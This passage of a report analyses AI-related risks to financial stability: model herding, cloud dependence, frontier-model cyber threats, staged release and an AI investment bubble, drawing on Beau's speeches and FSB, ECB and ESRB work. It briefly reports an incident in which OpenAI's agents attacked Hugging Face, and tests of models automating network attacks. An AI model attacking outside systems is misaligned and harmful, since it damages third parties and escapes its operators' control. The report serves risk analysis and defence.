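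This supports the direction of Beau's argument and adds the effect of speed, which he did not discuss. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Danielsson and Uthemann give a more balanced view of how likely trouble is. They write that AI could also stabilise the system, depending partly on the severity of an event and the AI's objectives, but they still expect more intense crises. A theoretical model can show what happens if data are shared and reactions are fast, but it cannot show how similar the tools in today's markets are.

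The evidence from older trading algorithms is mixed. Cook cited research in which high-speed algorithms reacting to the same signal caused excess volatility, and other studies in which correlated trading improved prices without causing excess volatility. Beau's warning about herding is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that AI is causing it in real markets.

### What dependence on suppliers can do

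The evidence on suppliers is more concrete, because large outages have already happened. In September 2026 Beau recalled that a fourteen-hour failure at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had suspended much of the online economy the year before. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a cyber security company, disabled 8.5 million computers around the world. Such failures can hit firms that use the same product even if they make different decisions and hold different assets.

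Neither outage involved an AI model, and Beau did not say what either cost French banks. They show how a shared failure spreads, but the harm from an AI outage would depend on what the AI was doing. A chatbot failure would keep customers waiting, while a bank whose fraud detection system failed would have to choose between blocking payments and letting them through unchecked. If many banks used the same supplier, they would all face that choice at once.

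A bank that relies on a supplier for an activity for long enough may also lose the ability to do it, and then the ability to judge whether the supplier does it well. Beau quoted Henri Verdier, a former head of the French state's digital services, who told a parliamentary inquiry that an organisation that no longer knows how to produce no longer knows how to buy. This loss of expertise also makes models harder to supervise, since the ACPR expects a bank to understand systems that came from outside.

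Beau's remaining reason was lock-in. When customers cannot easily leave, a supplier can raise prices or make them pay for features they do not need. He cited a study for CIGREF, an association of large French users of technology, which estimated that Europeans spend €264 billion a year on American cloud services and software. That figure includes all such spending across the economy, so it indicates the scale of the dependence but not how much lock-in adds to costs.

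He also raised the political danger of a "kill switch" on American digital services, a scenario that was long unthinkable but that the French government now considers. Unlike an outage, this would be deliberate, and engineers could not fix it. Beau thought French finance had perhaps been more careful than other sectors or countries because it had generally kept control of its most critical systems, but he gave no figures for this.

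### Would European suppliers help?

In June 2024, Beau proposed addressing the system-wide risks by encouraging European suppliers of AI, "in order to diversify the tools and therefore the risks". Whether this works depends on how many firms switch and how much the new models differ from existing ones.

If all 100 firms in the illustration moved from one American model to one European model with the same correlation of 0.5, their average error would stay at 0.71s. If only half moved, and the two models' errors were unrelated, it would fall to about 0.50s. But developers often train on similar data. With a correlation of 0.3 between firms using different models, the average error would be about 0.64s, so most of the reduction would be lost.

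A European model could also run on American cloud services and specialised hardware, two of the three layers Beau named in New York. An outage in either layer would then still affect its users. European suppliers are more useful as protection against a kill switch, provided that they control enough of those layers. That would benefit sovereignty, but banks could remain just as similar to one another. Switching to European suppliers may also mean less capable services or weaker security. Beau accepts that the largest cloud companies offer very capable services and state-of-the-art security, which is why firms choose them.

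In September 2026, Beau advised firms to list every critical dependence, from laptops to security equipment, and plan around it. He said they could use several cloud providers, keep critical data and applications on their own servers or a private cloud, or make sure they could move both elsewhere if they had to leave a provider. He also recommended open-source software, whose code anyone can use and adapt.

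These measures address different problems. A second cloud provider helps in an outage only if the bank can move its work there in time, and it doesn't reduce the risk from similar models if the bank runs the same model on both. An exit plan that works for one bank could fail if hundreds of banks tried to switch providers on the same day and the remaining providers ran short of capacity. Open-source AI would reduce lock-in, but banks that all chose the same open model would still share its errors.

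Beau said DORA's oversight of critical IT providers helps supervisors assess concentration, dependence and lock-in. This is useful, but it does not by itself give banks alternative suppliers. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to make it easier to deploy both technologies in Europe, and would create a single scale for rating how sovereign a cloud service is. Beau also praised the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, through which large German financial firms jointly audit the main cloud providers. Joint audits give customers more leverage with a supplier that each would struggle to influence alone.

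### The FSB, the BIS and the ECB

Beau spoke about three weeks before the BIS published the AI chapter of its *Annual Economic Report 2024*, and five months before the FSB's report of November 2024. He was early among officials, but an ECB article, described in Finance Magnates' *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance*, had already warned that market supply and demand could become distorted if many institutions used AI to allocate assets and relied on only a few providers.

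The BIS chapter, like Beau, warns that similar algorithms could amplify herding and procyclicality. It gives more attention to central banks' own use of AI, and proposes that they pool knowledge, data and tools. In Zurich the following week, Beau also called for central banks to share good practice, but added that some of their data are too confidential for an outside cloud. He said institutions should do more of the work themselves when a task is more critical.

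The FSB's 2024 report groups the main threats under supplier dependence, market correlation, cyber attacks and weaknesses in models and data. According to Hansen and Lee's summary, the FSB's concern about correlation is that widespread use of AI could make firms' modelling approaches more uniform. All four threats appear in Beau's June speech, but this overlap is weaker confirmation of his view than it looks, because he may have influenced the FSB's thinking through its vulnerabilities group. The FSB discusses fraud and disinformation at more length than his June speech did. The call for European suppliers is Beau's own, and a global body would be unlikely to make it.

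In October 2025 the FSB examined how authorities could monitor these risks, using supplier concentration as its case study. It found that most authorities were at an early stage and lacked good data. Beau's inventory of dependencies would help if supervisors collected the results in a common format, since one bank's list cannot show which suppliers its competitors use.

The ECB's latest work suggests that the dependence has not eased. The foreword to its November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) said that heavy reliance on a few outside providers amplifies operational risk. A study in the same issue, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), found that a shared technology can expose institutions to common risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial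 stability* (2026). A bank that uses a model to score loans and a fund that uses the same model to pick shares could both suffer if it fails, even if they never make the same trade.

About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, about 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024. The study calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers, much as Beau and the FSB do. It also recommends changing market safeguards. Trading halts, an existing safeguard, can slow a wave of selling whatever caused it. None of Beau's remedies for similar tools and supplier dependence acts on trading itself.

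## Cyber attacks and a fall in AI investment

A bank that used no AI could still lose money because of it. Criminals could use AI to break into the bank's systems, and a fall in the value of AI companies could hurt its investments and its borrowers.

### How AI adds to cyber risk

In Singapore in November 2024, Beau called cyber risk the financial sector's number one operational risk. He said AI made attackers more dangerous, for instance by helping them write malicious software and imitate voices. By September 2026 he had added that the most advanced systems find weaknesses in computer code.

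Beau also said in September that firms' own AI systems become targets, either in themselves or as a way into whatever they connect to. An intruder gains far more from an agent that can read customer files and start payments than from a chatbot that answers general questions. This is the only route that requires a bank to use AI, and the risk grows as banks let AI do more.

A third route is through the technical links between systems. In New York, Beau said that these links were multiplying and creating new vulnerabilities, which AI made worse, but he did not explain how a weakness spreads from one firm to another. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, explained this in a July report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Financial firms run much the same software,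 so one flaw can expose many of them. An attacker who compromises a supplier or a popular open-source component can also reach everyone who uses it.

Beau called AI a "double-edged tool" and used payments as his example. A fraudster can use a synthetic voice to persuade a customer to send money, while the bank can use AI to notice that the payment does not fit the customer's habits. The bank has the harder job. For example, its tool might stop 90% of fraudulent transfers and 0.5% of genuine ones. If 100 of a million transfers were fraudulent, the tool would catch 90 frauds but also hold up about 5,000 genuine transfers, or roughly 56 for every fraud caught. Better AI would catch more frauds and hold up fewer genuine transfers, but the bank would still have to answer to its customers, while a fraudster loses very little when an attempt fails.

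The ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage for the next few years and defenders to have it in the long run. Its main reason is the speed at which attackers can now exploit patches. When a software company issues a patch to fix a flaw, attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn that information into a working attack, and the ESRB reports that frontier models can do it in minutes or hours.

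Suppose a bank takes ten days to test and install a patch. If attackers need three weeks to exploit the flaw, the bank finishes eleven days ahead of them, but if they need one day, it is exposed for nine. Skipping the tests would shorten the exposure but could bring down the bank's own systems, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did to other companies in 2024. MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the FSB warned in June that rushed patching could add to the problem.

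Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute provide some evidence that attackers' tools have improved. The institute tests models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the attack on average, and a few months later the newest could finish it on the same budget. A simulation may be easier to attack than a bank whose staff are watching for intruders, and the ESRB acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited.

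In June 2026, however, the European supervisory authorities found that relatively few of the major IT incidents firms had reported under DORA were cyber incidents, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*. This is reassuring about the defences banks had built by then, but it is weak evidence about models that only appeared that spring.

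### Why DORA no longer seemed enough

In 2024 Beau presented DORA as part of Europe's answer to the cyber threat. In New York he described one of its main tools, threat-led penetration testing, in which "red teams" attack the live systems of the most important institutions as real attackers would. He also wanted firms to share information about new threats, and authorities to cooperate across borders and with cyber security agencies. The tests can uncover weaknesses that a review of documents would miss. But DORA requires them only once every three years, and the models' scores on the British test rose sharply within months.

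In September 2026 Beau still called DORA a robust framework, flexible enough to cover new uses of AI. He noted that the AI Act's cyber security duties also cover the most powerful general-purpose models. Yet he thought these rules were "probably" insufficient for the most advanced models, whose designers struggle to control how dangerous they are. He cited an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

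This change of mind is narrower than it may seem. Under DORA, nobody has a say in when a developer releases a model that criminals might use against a bank. A bank could comply fully with DORA and still face much stronger attackers. The AI Act does apply to developers, so Beau must think its duties are too weak or too slow for these models, but he did not say which.

The ACPR is now arguing internationally for three safeguards. Developers would release the most powerful models gradually and in a controlled way. "Trusted partners", for example within the G7 group of large economies, would get access first. Europe, among others, would build an independent capacity to evaluate models. The European Commission supports this last idea in its action plan on AI and cyber security.

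Staged release gives defenders a head start until attackers get a comparable model. The ESRB thinks they probably will eventually, through leaks, theft, open release or their own development. Independent evaluation would mean that supervisors don't have to rely on a developer's own account of how dangerous its model is. The evaluators would also need early access, and Beau did not explain how Europe would secure it from companies that are nearly all American or Chinese.

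### The ESRB, the ECB and the FSB

Other authorities had reached similar conclusions over the summer. The ESRB raised its cyber risk rating from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to Banque de France's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). On 7 July it published a formal alert, *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). The same day, the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board wrote to the heads of the largest euro area banks (Buch, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026).

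On 31 August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk was the most immediate concern about frontier models (FSB, 2026). He also wrote that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing how developers release these models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*.

| | Audience | View of existing rules | Main request |
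|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB, June | EU and national authorities | No fully effective framework if attacks hit many institutions at once | Timely access for the whole EU to new frontier models |
| ECB, July | Heads of the largest banks | DORA remains "highly relevant and valid" | An action plan from each bank by 31 October |
| FSB, August | G20 ministers and governors | Many countries lack protocols for model release | Safe release of models; firms able to recover from attacks |
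| Beau, September | Securities lawyers | DORA is robust, but the rules are probably insufficient for the most advanced models | Staged release, trusted partners, independent evaluation |

The ECB and the ESRB seem to disagree about how new the risks from AI are, mostly because they address different audiences. Buch told the banks that AI brings no entirely new risks but makes existing ones faster and larger, while the ESRB described a "paradigm shift". A bank can patch its own systems faster, as the ECB wants, but it cannot repair a supplier's software or an open-source component that thousands of firms share. Beau's position is compatible with both, since he keeps DORA for the banks and asks for more from the developers.

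The ECB made the most concrete demands. It wanted each plan to assign responsibilities, set deadlines, and put faster patching, better detection and checks on suppliers first. To free up staff, it postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027. These plans cover only the largest banks. The ACPR's June message to the trade federations also reached smaller firms, but Beau said it recommended basic defences and faster patching, and he mentioned no plan or deadline. A&O Shearman, a law firm, expects national supervisors to make demands like the ECB's in due course.

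The FSB has the widest reach but offers the fewest specifics. Bailey asked firms and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several firms (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). In October, the FSB also finalised its sound practices for adopting AI (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*). It did not design them for frontier models, although some would help, according to Orrick (2026).

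### The dilemma over Claude Mythos

Beau used Claude Mythos, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic, to show how hard it is for a bank to decide whether to use such models. He thinks they will become indispensable for security teams because they can find weaknesses and write fixes automatically. But a bank often has to give the model very wide access to its systems to get the full benefit. This access gives attackers a new way in and could move the sector's valuable information to a few large suppliers outside Europe.

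He did not say what a bank should decide. Part of the problem looks manageable, because a bank could give the model copies of its software in an isolated environment, without access to customer data. The resulting list of unrepaired flaws would still be very valuable to a thief. The ECB accepts AI tools for this work if the bank first assesses the risks and keeps people in charge.

If a European model found fewer flaws, choosing it would leave more for attackers to discover. For a bank's most exposed systems, refusing the best available tool is probably riskier than using it, since attackers will use the best tool they can get.

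### What staged access costs those who wait

Many European banks have not been able to use the most capable cyber models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both companies limited to selected organisations in the first half of 2026. The ESRB reports that American institutions got access first, then institutions in a few other countries, and later some in the EU, but not in every member state. By July Anthropic had suspended access to its latest models for all customers, citing US export controls that restricted them to US nationals.

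A bank without access still benefits if a trusted partner finds a flaw in common software and the supplier issues a patch that everyone can install. But nobody else will search the software the bank wrote for itself, and each new patch helps attackers target firms that are slow to install it. Small banks are likely to be slower because specialists and security tools cost them about as much as they cost large banks.

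The ESRB also said that funding could become more expensive and business could move elsewhere if investors thought European defences were weaker. It warned that giving access only to certain institutions or countries would fragment the EU's single market in finance.

That warning is in tension with Beau's example of trusted partners at the level of the G7, because France, Germany and Italy are the only EU countries in the G7. The EU also takes part in G7 meetings, so a scheme could cover all 27 EU countries, but Beau did not say whether it should.

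Releasing everything at once would be worse, because attackers would get the same tools on the same day. The harm from waiting depends on how long the first stage lasts and who it includes. Including the companies and volunteers who maintain widely used software would protect more banks than adding a few more large banks. The ESRB also suggests extending existing industry initiatives to frontier models, which would let smaller firms share the expense.

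### Business failures

Beau also described how AI could lead to a financial crisis through its effects on the economy, without a cyber attack. In New York in March 2025, he said AI could restructure whole sectors and move many jobs between them, with more bankruptcies in some sectors and speculative bubbles in others. These changes could then destabilise finance. In September 2026, he repeated the point about bankruptcies. He didn't name the sectors or estimate the losses either time.

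Restructuring can hurt banks even when it makes the economy richer. Suppose a bank lends €10 million to each of ten companies at 4% interest. AI ruins one of them, and the bank recovers half of that loan, so it loses €5 million. The other nine may double their profits, but they still pay only €3.6 million in interest in total. A shareholder in all ten companies could make a large gain, while the bank loses €1.4 million before its own costs.

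If a sector declines over fifteen years, banks can raise their rates or stop lending to it as old loans run off, but they have much less room to adjust if the decline takes two years. So far the signs of change are in hiring. Emmanuel Moulin, the governor of the Banque de France, said in Barcelona that the companies furthest ahead with AI were already recruiting less, especially among the young, according to Les News Eco's *Bulle de l’IA, dette, emplois* (2026). That is some evidence of restructuring, but it does not show that more companies are failing.

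### A disorderly fall in markets

In March 2025, Beau listed bubbles as one of several risks. Eighteen months later, he treated a market fall as a more immediate danger than cyber attacks. He said that the amounts invested in AI, and the hopes behind them, were adding to a debate about a possible bubble, and that a sudden change in expectations could cause a disorderly correction. He did not say that there was a bubble.

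A small disappointment about growth can cause a large fall in share prices. In a standard formula, the value of a share is next year's dividend divided by the return investors require minus the dividend growth they expect. If they require 8% and expect 5% growth, the share is worth about 33 times the dividend. If they come to expect 4%, it is worth 25 times, a drop of a quarter, even though the company is still growing. A rise in the required return from 8% to 9% would have the same effect.

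Borrowing can make such a fall disorderly. An investor who holds €100 of shares, half of them bought with borrowed money, has €80 of shares and €50 of debt after a 20% fall. To bring the debt back to half the value of the shares, the investor has to sell €20 of shares, a quarter of what is left. When many investors do this together, they push prices down again. Bailey similarly warned in his August letter that more borrowing in equity markets, high valuations and optimism about AI could amplify a correction.

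Moulin went further than his deputy in the Barcelona speech, which Les News Eco reported on 4 November. He said Europeans own 15% to 20% of American securities, so a fall in the United States would spread to Europe. He pointed to the gap between what technology companies were spending and what they were earning from AI. He said they had first paid for this investment mainly with equity but were now relying more and more on debt, at a time of high interest rates.

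The chip maker Nvidia was worth more than $5 trillion in August, according to Ara's *ECB experts warn that the AI bubble is close to bursting* (2026). If Europeans own the same share of Nvidia as of American securities in general, a 30% fall in that company's value alone would cost them, by a rough estimate, at least $225 billion to $300 billion. Savers and funds would bear much of the loss, which would be painful but would not necessarily threaten any bank.

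Moulin's point about debt is the stronger reason for a supervisor to worry. Suppose a company builds a data centre for €100 million and it turns out to be worth €60 million. If shareholders paid for all of it, they lose €40 million and nobody defaults. If the company borrowed €80 million against it and has no other assets, the shareholders lose their €20 million and the lenders lose another €20 million. FSB members raised the same concern at their meeting in Basel on 16 and 17 November, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (2026).

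By then the concern was common among central banks. Ara's *The ECB warns of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that the ECB said in May that the largest AI companies might be overvalued. Both the ECB and the US Federal Reserve raised the risk again in November, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026). High prices can still prove justified if the profits arrive. The reason to prepare is the damage that disappointing profits would do, which the shift to debt has increased.

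Beau proposed much less for dealing with a fall in AI investment than for dealing with cyber attacks. He called for close monitoring of economic and financial imbalances but proposed no specific measure, such as testing banks against a collapse in AI shares or making them hold more capital. He also wants Europe to speed up its own investment in AI and computing capacity. That may well be right for competitiveness, but if the boom ends badly, Europe will have bought some of its data centres when prices were near their peak.

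A cyber attack and a fall in AI investment could also happen together. At their June meeting, members of the FSB (2026) were particularly concerned that a combination of shocks could trigger several vulnerabilities at once. When prices fall sharply, clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, demand more collateral within hours. A firm whose payment systems were down after an attack could miss that deadline even if it had the money.
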